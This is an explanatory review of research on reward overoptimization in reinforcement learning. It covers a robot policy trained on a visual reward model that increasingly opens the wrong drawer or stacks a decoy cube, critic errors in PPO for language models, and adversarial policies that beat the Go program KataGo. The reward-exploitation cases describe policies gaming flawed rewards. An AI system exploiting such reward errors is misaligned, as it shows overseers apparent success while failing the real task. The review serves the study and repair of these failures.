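Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

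σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy can move. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt.

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 2.8 at K = 4 and 3.9 at K = 7.6. Above K = 7.6, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, because the data no longer identify better answers, but it can still let the policy exploit errors. This suggests letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

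To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Adding data therefore helps very little, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

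A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies; they used best-of-N and reweighted existing answers according to the tilted-policy formula, so their experiments leave out any new behaviour that reinforcement learning might discover.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

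In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault that grew while the true success rate was rising, which made it harder to notice than a falling gold reward. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight camera frames and the instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded.

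The researchers used the simulator's state to grade each attempt. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer by more than another 20 millimetres. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and had wrong-object failures 14.1% of the time. Training with PPO changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
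|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase is well within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and optimizer were the same, so the difference in wrong-object failures must come from the reward.

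The result also held on a real robot arm. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies without further training, in 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. The success rate rose with both rewards.

Robometer had looked accurate before training. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that neither opened the middle drawer nor moved the upper one far. Robometer ranked successes above these failures 91.4% of the time, and above the 72 wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

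0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Shapira and colleagues proved, for sycophancy, that weak optimization makes an outcome more common if its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it replaces. By this rule, successes and wrong-object failures both replaced the low-scoring failures, because both scored well above the overall average. Opening the wrong drawer could become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one.

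Comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training shows this. In five runs from another starting policy, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Stronger optimization can produce the more familiar decline in success rate. This happened in two runs with a simpler kind of policy, where training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour and wrong-object failures came to dominate.

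Rewarding failures (false positives) may also do more harm than failing to reward successes (false negatives). *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two errors in rewards from vision-language models and found that false positives lowered the final training score more.

### Predicting the fault and repairing the reward

The explanation depends only on how the reward scores the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The test therefore had to compare the scores of decoy stacks with those of target stacks rather than with those of all attempts.

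The researchers made predictions for three arrangements of the cubes. In the first, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so they predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% with training. In the other two arrangements, they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. One of these two arrangements was the same as the first except that the two cubes were swapped.

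The check was correct in all nine studies, including seven where the researchers made the prediction before training. It requires 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to think of the fault in advance and label the attempts that show it. The evidence covers only two tasks, both involving a robot that confuses one object with another.

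Training less aggressively slowed the growth of wrong-object failures but didn't prevent it, so the researchers changed the reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the camera frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer no longer looked like progress, because the new frames showed that drawer in its original position.

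With the repaired reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained with this reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, which confirms that the reset was responsible for the improvement. A simpler rule, giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can return objects to their original positions during training.

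### Combining several reward models

Separately trained reward models often disagree about unfamiliar answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this disagreement to make the reward more conservative. They compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble (a group of reward models): the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the scores' variance.

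Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a better answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2, so one faulty model is enough to mislead the policy. Using the lowest score instead favors the better answer, 1.5 to 1. Another option is to subtract λ times the variance from the mean. The bad answer's variance is 4, so λ = 0.5 lowers its score to 0, but λ = 0.1 lowers it only to 1.6, which still beats 1.5.

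Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design and added a more realistic version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Combining the reward models' scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, reduced overoptimization and improved performance with both clean and noisy labels. Taking the lowest score resembles TD3's use of the lower of two critics, but TD3 applies the minimum to estimates of future reward, while this method applies it to the reward itself.

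Ensembles don't remove the problem, as Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also concluded in 2023. If all five reward models score a bad answer 6, the lowest score is 6 and the variance is 0, so neither reveals the error. For example, Robometer and RoboReward-8B each gave wrong-object failures nearly the same average score as successes, so using the lower of their two scores would probably not have prevented the fault.

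Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

Xue also used a single model but averaged its scores over six wordings of the scoring instruction and twelve settings of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scoring layer. The gold reward rose throughout the run with the averaged scores, but rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model.

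The improvement in the policy may have come mostly from a more accurate reward model, so it does not necessarily contradict the finding that a mean offers no protection. Xue's method also put a scoring instruction in the reward model's input during training. In a separate test with a larger model, this instruction alone raised accuracy on one dataset from 64.3% to 73.0%, and the full method reached 75.5%. Averaging over six wordings takes about six times as much computation as using one.

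### Updating the reward model during training

If a reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help if each of k rounds moves the policy by d/k and uses a new reward model:

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This adds βd log k to the result of a single round of length d. The formula assumes that every round works as well as the first, so four rounds could achieve four times the highest gain of one. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, but they say it must break down when k is large enough.

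*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the reward model without new human labels. The reward model has access to the policy's internal activations. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to every prompt and trains the reward model to score the higher one above the lower one.

For a Llama model trained with RLOO, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses another language model to judge chat answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. In a summarization task with a different model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to as much as 78.6%. Updating only an ordinary reward model's scoring layer, without the activations, lowered the summarization win rate to 66.9%.

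Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, add a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score for a prompt. Answers that score well above this prediction become good training examples, those that score well below it become bad ones, and the rest are left out. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. With a frozen policy, accuracy reached only 76.5%, about the same as with further training on existing data, so most of the gain required a changing policy.

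Accuracy depended heavily on the method of separating good answers from bad ones. It fell to about 69% when the researchers used the actual average of each group's scores instead of the learned prediction.

The improved reward model also gave a somewhat better policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the starting policy won 31.9% of its comparisons. Training with the original reward model lowered this to 30.2%, while training a new policy with the improved reward model raised it to 33.9%. As in the other study, language models judged the answers.

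These results show that self-updating can improve some reward models, but they are weak evidence that it prevents overoptimization. Neither study tracked an independent gold reward as the policy moved further from its starting point. The labels also come from the reward model's own scores, so if the model scores a bad answer highly, the update uses that answer as a good example and can strengthen the error. New human comparisons could correct that error.

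### Improvement under random rewards

A policy can also improve when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. The best-known case comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

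Random rewards have the same average for every answer, so the expected policy gradient is zero without clipping. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping makes the expected update nonzero. With the usual limits, one round of updates can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes code-style reasoning, which often works well on mathematics problems.

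Another explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Others disagree with both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that the training data in its experiments did not overlap with Qwen's. Another proposal is that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

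*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the last explanation by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

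When both versions of the model trained on the earlier version's answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When both trained on the later version's answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference between two models trained on the same answers, so the starting model must also matter.

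In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random updates can make existing abilities easier to use if the prompt brings out the relevant behaviour.

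The effect is less dependable than the best runs suggest. In one set of 16 runs, the best went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy, but the other 15 gained less than half a percentage point on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about the correct answers that the rewards did not contain. Average gains avoid this problem, but a model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to improve than to get worse, so random changes could raise average accuracy without consistently pushing the model in a useful direction.

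These results complicate experiments on reward-model errors, because a policy that improves with one reward model might have improved as much with almost any reward. Training the same model with random rewards provides a control. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful, so the comparison also needs problems that the model hasn't seen.

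## Measurements of critics inside language-model training

With a right-or-wrong reward and γ = 1, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability because a language model can restart from any point in its own text. They stop an answer partway, let the model finish it many times and count how often the result is right. They then compare this success rate, a Monte Carlo estimate of the value, with the critic's prediction at the same point.

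### Precision and cost

If the model finishes the answer K times and each continuation has a true probability p of success, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/K). At p = 0.5, that is 0.125 with 16 continuations, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256.

Changes in value are harder to measure than single values because the estimates at both ends have sampling error. Suppose the true value rises from 0.49 to 0.51 over a few sentences. With 128 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, three times the true change. The measured change has the right sign only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would seem to get the direction wrong for more than a third of such changes.

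Checking a critic precisely takes a lot of computation. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 5.9 million continuations to examine two training runs at five checkpoints each, on only 64 problems. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started with 128 continuations at each of 19 points in 64 answers, then added more until the 95% confidence interval was within 4 percentage points either way or the total reached 256. When the probability being estimated is 0.5, even 256 continuations leave a margin of about 6 points.

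Shan and colleagues spread their samples more widely, drawing 16 continuations from each of 14,190 partial answers. This works well for averages over many partial answers, although sampling noise alone can add as much as 0.016 to the measured mean squared error.

### Good overall scores and poor choices between steps

In *VinePPO*, an early use of this method in language-model training, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and checked the critic against 256 continuations from each reasoning step.

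Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and found that, for most of training, the PPO critic picked the best one hardly more often than chance. The critic still looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for), which was between 0.7 and 0.9. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorized typical openings and generalized poorly to the more varied text that follows.

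A critic can predict outcomes well without being able to tell which step in an answer is better, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 throughout every answer to the easier problems and 0.05 throughout every answer to the harder ones has an explained variance of 0.81, but its predictions contain no information about which step is better.

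The paper's own method, VinePPO, estimates values by sampling instead of using a critic. At each reasoning step, the model finishes the answer nine times, and the average outcome becomes the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The extra continuations made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

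The two methods shared all other settings, so the improvement must come from the advantage estimates. VinePPO changes these estimates in two ways. Its values are more accurate, and it uses them in place of the answer's final outcome, so luck in later steps no longer affects the credit for an earlier one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a more accurate baseline would help by itself.

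### Biases in long answers

PPO can fail when answers are long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition mathematics. With standard PPO settings, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the failure to two problems with the critic.

Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. Yuan and colleagues found that the resulting advantages were too high for early tokens, and they argue that this bias shortened the answers.

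The error formula for generalized advantage estimation (GAE) suggests a more direct mechanism. When λ is below 1, a critic that overrates all unfinished answers discourages the policy from stopping, while one that underrates them trains it to stop early.

The other problem is that the critic's training target for early tokens gives little direct weight to the final reward. With λ = 0.95, that reward counts for 0.6% of the target at a token 100 steps earlier, and for less than one part in a hundred billion at 500 steps. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own later estimates, so early values depend on a long chain of bootstrapping.

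The paper's remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a frozen policy, using the actual outcomes as targets. During main training, it keeps λ = 1 for the critic but uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages. On recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, PPO scored 5.6%, VC-PPO without separate λ values scored 29.4%, and the full method scored 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%.

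Training the critic in advance clearly helped, and the answers no longer collapsed. The evidence about decaying rewards is weaker. The version without separate λ values scored the same on AIME and a science benchmark as a run with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If the two are the same run, its critic had no decay problem, and the last 12.5 points came from reducing noise in the policy's advantages.

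*VAPO* (2025) adopts both techniques and gives the same explanation for the collapse. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, VAPO scored lower than PPO with a 4-billion-parameter model (32.0 against 34.6) and about the same with an 8-billion one (37.6 against 37.5). Their PPO already used λ = 1 throughout, which removes most of the bias that VC-PPO was designed to fix.

### Larger critics and pairs of critics

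Shan and colleagues found that larger and smaller critics reached similar errors when predicting a policy's success. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tuning the training for each size and repeating it with ten random seeds. The results at every size varied sharply between seeds.

The researchers suggest that an ordinary critic is limited because it must produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, some value functions provably require more sequential steps than a fixed-depth network can perform. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematics answers are this hard to compute.

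GenAC replaces the ordinary critic with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. This critic's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary critic, and it improved steadily as it got larger. It also ranked possible next steps better, choosing the best of eight candidates 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

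A capable model is not necessarily a good critic. GPT-5, which was given a description of the policy but was not trained on its results, had an error of 0.129. A critic has to predict how often a particular, weaker model will correctly finish a partial solution, which is a different task from judging whether the partial solution is correct.

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters was useful for training a policy with 8 billion, though not as good as a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, and so made nearly the same errors.

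The researchers then gave each critic a different half of the answers to every problem, which made the critics' estimates diverge and improved the policy. Their full method, AsyPPO, beat PPO by more than 6 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 with larger ones, while using 20% less memory. It can also skip policy updates in the states where the two critics agree most closely. In one test that reused data heavily, skipping a fifth of states this way added about 6 points, so more accurate values may not be the main source of the improvement.

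### Predictions that stay flat

Li and colleagues found that the measured chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one point in an answer to the next, while the PPO critic's prediction barely changed. They call this value flattening.

They trace it partly to the loss. With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the critic's target is R at every token. Let vₜ be its prediction at token t, T the number of tokens and v̄ the average prediction over the answer. Writing vₜ − R as (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R) and squaring gives a cross term, 2(v̄ − R)(vₜ − v̄), which sums to zero over the answer. Therefore

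(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer. Replacing the predictions for any one answer with their average therefore lowers the loss.

Flat predictions aren't necessarily best over many answers. Suppose an answer starts with a value of 0.5, and its first step leads equally often to a state worth 0.9 or one worth 0.1. Predicting 0.5 at both positions gives an average loss of 0.25. Predicting the true values raises the variance term from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the first term from 0.25 to 0.13, for a total of 0.17. The loss favours flat predictions only if the critic can't tell the good state from the bad one. Telling them apart is difficult in language-model training, where almost every partial answer is new.

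Li and colleagues also blame redundancy. Neighbouring states differ by one token, and the critic's gradients at nearby positions are very similar. Thousands of positions in one answer therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent examples would.

To reduce the critic's errors, SP³O trains it at only three points in each answer, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the tokens. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes predictions at every token, and the policy's training stays the same. SP³O reduced the error in the shape of the predictions by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5 to 50.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

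The score depended heavily on which points were used. Three random points gave 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Neither proposed cause of flattening explains this, because with random points the variance term still covers only three predictions, and the two closest points are on average an eighth of the answer apart, or 500 tokens in a 4,000-token answer. Random points may do worse partly because they can miss the end of the answer. Removing the extra point at 95% lowered the score to 44.1 and raised the rate of repetitive answers from 1.1% to 18.3%.

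### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic at least predicts the direction of change correctly. They divided answers at nine evenly spaced points and compared the critic's predicted change between neighbouring points with the measured change. The PPO critic predicted the right sign 50.34% of the time after 100 policy updates and 45.91% after 500.

A result below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the critic misjudges individual steps. Under a fixed policy, the expected change in the true value is zero, but rises can be more common than falls. For example, an answer's value might rise from 0.9 to 1 nine times in ten and fall to 0 otherwise. A critic whose predictions drifted slightly downwards along every answer would get the sign of most of these changes wrong.

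The paper's alternative critic, TPPO, is based on Bayes' rule. Each new token is evidence about whether the answer will be right:

new odds of success = old odds × P(token | answer ends right) / P(token | answer ends wrong)

Suppose a partial answer has a 0.5 chance of ending up correct, and the next token appears at this point in 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The odds of success go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the chance rises to 0.75. If the following token is nine times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, the odds fall to 1:3 and the chance to 0.25. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these multiplications into additions: 0 + 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1.

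An ordinary critic predicts each value separately, whereas the TPPO critic outputs one number per token and converts the running sum into a probability. Training compares each probability with the final outcome using a cross-entropy loss, and it needs no extra labels. Bayes' rule describes the true values, but the critic is not guaranteed to learn each token's correct contribution.

Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 41.6 when trained with TPPO and 34.6 with PPO, and an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 45.9 with TPPO and 37.5 with PPO.

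### How PPO learns with a critic near chance

These experiments used λ = 1, where the critic's values serve only as a baseline and their errors cancel on average. Each token's advantage is R − V, where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As long as V lies between 0 and 1, training makes every token in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, and the critic affects only the size of the update. Useful steps appear more often in right answers, so they gain probability over many samples even if the critic's values don't reflect their usefulness.

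The critic helps by reducing noise. If the reward R is 0 or 1, the true value is V and the baseline is b, the average of (R − b)² is V(1 − V) + (V − b)². When V = 0.9, this is 0.09 with a perfect baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. A critic that estimates only how hard each problem is can remove much of this noise, because problems vary widely in difficulty.

A comparison in the same paper supports this account. SPPO, which estimates success once per problem and uses that estimate for every token, scored 35.6 and 38.0 with the two models. These scores were slightly higher than PPO's, so the PPO critic's token-by-token predictions apparently added nothing useful.

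### Does better tracking explain the better policies?

Wang and colleagues attribute their gains to a critic that tracks changes in value more accurately. Their most controlled test of the critic compares the TPPO critic with an ordinary one, using a fixed policy and the same loss for both. The ordinary critic got the direction of change right 50.70% of the time and the TPPO critic 52.71%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 51.14% and 53.94%.

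Such a small difference seems unlikely to produce a gain of 8 points, but the measure may understate the improvement. It gives a tiny change the same weight as a drop from 0.9 to 0, and sampling noise keeps even a perfect critic below 100%. The gap in direction accuracy was also larger during joint training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points from update 200 onwards. TPPO's values were also closer to the measured ones at every point tested in AIME answers, which could reduce noise even if the critic gets the direction of small changes wrong.

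In the paper's most impressive measurement, TPPO's advantages had the same sign as advantages computed from Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right sign unless all 128 continuations had the same result as the original answer. In that case the reference advantage is exactly zero, and almost any prediction counts as wrong.

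Such cases were probably more common in the answers written by the PPO policy. After 400 updates, the measured value changed between neighbouring points in 47.5% of cases for PPO and 67.3% for TPPO, a difference of 19.8 points, while the gain in sign accuracy was 19.9 points. After 100 updates, the difference was 1.9 points and the gain was 1.8. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from differences between the policies' answers rather than from the critic.

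Other changes could also have improved the policy. The ordinary PPO critic's output has no upper limit, so a prediction of 1.1 would make training discourage a right answer. Giving that critic a bounded output and a cross-entropy loss improved PPO, though not to TPPO's level. TPPO with a squared-error loss did much worse than either, so its design works only with the right loss. TPPO also produced smaller gradients, and its policy stayed more random. A lower learning rate or an explicit reward for randomness might have had some of the same benefit.

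The strength of the baseline also matters. Li and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used nearly the same benchmarks, but their ordinary PPO scored 48.5, which is 11 points higher than the PPO run in the TPPO paper and higher than TPPO itself. The two studies used different training problems, among other things, and these differences had a larger effect than the new critic.

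The same question applies to SP³O, which also uses λ = 1 and improves both the critic and the policy. Li and colleagues note that the cancellation proof does not cover cases such as finite batches and clipping, where a better baseline could still help. A direct test would use Monte Carlo values as the baseline, add errors of known size and shape, and leave everything else unchanged.

### Dropping the critic or repairing it

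Methods such as GRPO and RLOO avoid the problem by using the average reward of several answers as the baseline. The table compares GRPO with ordinary and repaired critics. Scores are percentages and are comparable only within a row:

| Study and policy size | PPO | GRPO | Repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 32 billion | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 (VC-PPO) |
| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion | 50.9 (VC-PPO) | 50.0 | 51.9 (GenAC) |
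| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 (SP³O) |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 (SP³O) |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 (TPPO) |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 (TPPO) |

When PPO doesn't collapse, it scores within 2 points of GRPO, as one would expect if an ordinary critic mainly learns how difficult each problem is. GRPO estimates that difficulty from its group of answers, without a second large model. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GRPO update takes 0.6 times as much computation as a PPO update, a GenAC update 2.1 times as much, and a VinePPO update 4.3 times as much. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model also needs 112 gigabytes of memory during training.

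The repaired critics did best in every row, but each study tested its own method, and some of the margins are small. GenAC's 51.9 comes from one run, and the best of three VC-PPO runs reached 51.2. RLOO scored 49.9 in the same study. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9. A fair comparison with GenAC or VinePPO would also give GRPO the same amount of computation, to use on more answers or longer training. SP³O and TPPO add little computation to PPO, so their advantage over GRPO is easier to justify.

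Critics have a clearer advantage when each problem gets only one attempt, because GRPO then has no group to average. With one answer per problem instead of eight, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 44.9 when trained with TPPO, compared with 37.4 with PPO. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers expect critics to help most on long tasks, where repeated attempts take a lot of computation. The measurements so far come mostly from mathematics problems that a model can attempt many times.

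## Errors found in finished systems: Go programs and chat assistants

Developers and users discover some errors in value and reward models only after a system is finished and in use. These cases show that serious errors can remain after full-scale training and ordinary testing. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody changed the value model while keeping everything else the same.

### How a Go program learns from its own search

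In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses an improved version of the same method.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. Each "visit" follows one line of play down the tree, favouring moves that have a high probability or have led to high values so far. When the line reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move along the line.

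KataGo trains on games against itself. The policy head learns to imitate the search, so if the search spent 700 of its 1,000 visits on one move, the target probability for that move is about 0.7. The value head learns to predict who won the game. If the value head overrates the positions that follow a bad move, the search spends more visits on that move, and the policy head can learn to give it a higher probability.

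KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a game provides a lot of information about which moves work but only one final result. The value head therefore learns more slowly and from noisier data than the policy head.

The results of these games correct many of the value head's errors, but they only show what happens when KataGo plays both sides. Suppose the value head wrongly rates a group of stones as safe. If the opponent's search never finds the capture, the group survives, and the result of the game supports the mistaken estimate.

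### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass and then passed too. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. In a sample of 250 games, the value head always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

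The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. This adversary lost every game against the new version, even though the value head was unchanged, because the error could no longer lead KataGo to pass too early. Using 8 visits of search per move also helped, reducing the adversary's win rate to 15%, probably because two passes end the game, so even a short search reaches the real result.

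Training a new adversary against the restricted KataGo produced a much more serious attack. This adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones that connects back to itself. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works against KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
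|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so either could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The adversary plays at about the level of a novice and loses to human amateurs.

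People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a public Go server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, also lost to Pelrine when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more Go programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

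### Value head, policy head or search

The value head misjudges these positions. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, but the network's evaluation changed dramatically, even without search, so the network was responding to the ring itself.

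The policy head is also flawed. KataGo lost all 1,000 games it played without search, where its moves come directly from the policy head. However, the policy head learned from searches that relied on the value head, and the two heads share most of their network, so these losses don't show where the problem started.

Large increases in search corrected some of KataGo's mistakes but not others. The researchers selected ten positions where KataGo had made the decisive mistake at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. KataGo did not find the right move in any of these, even with a billion visits.

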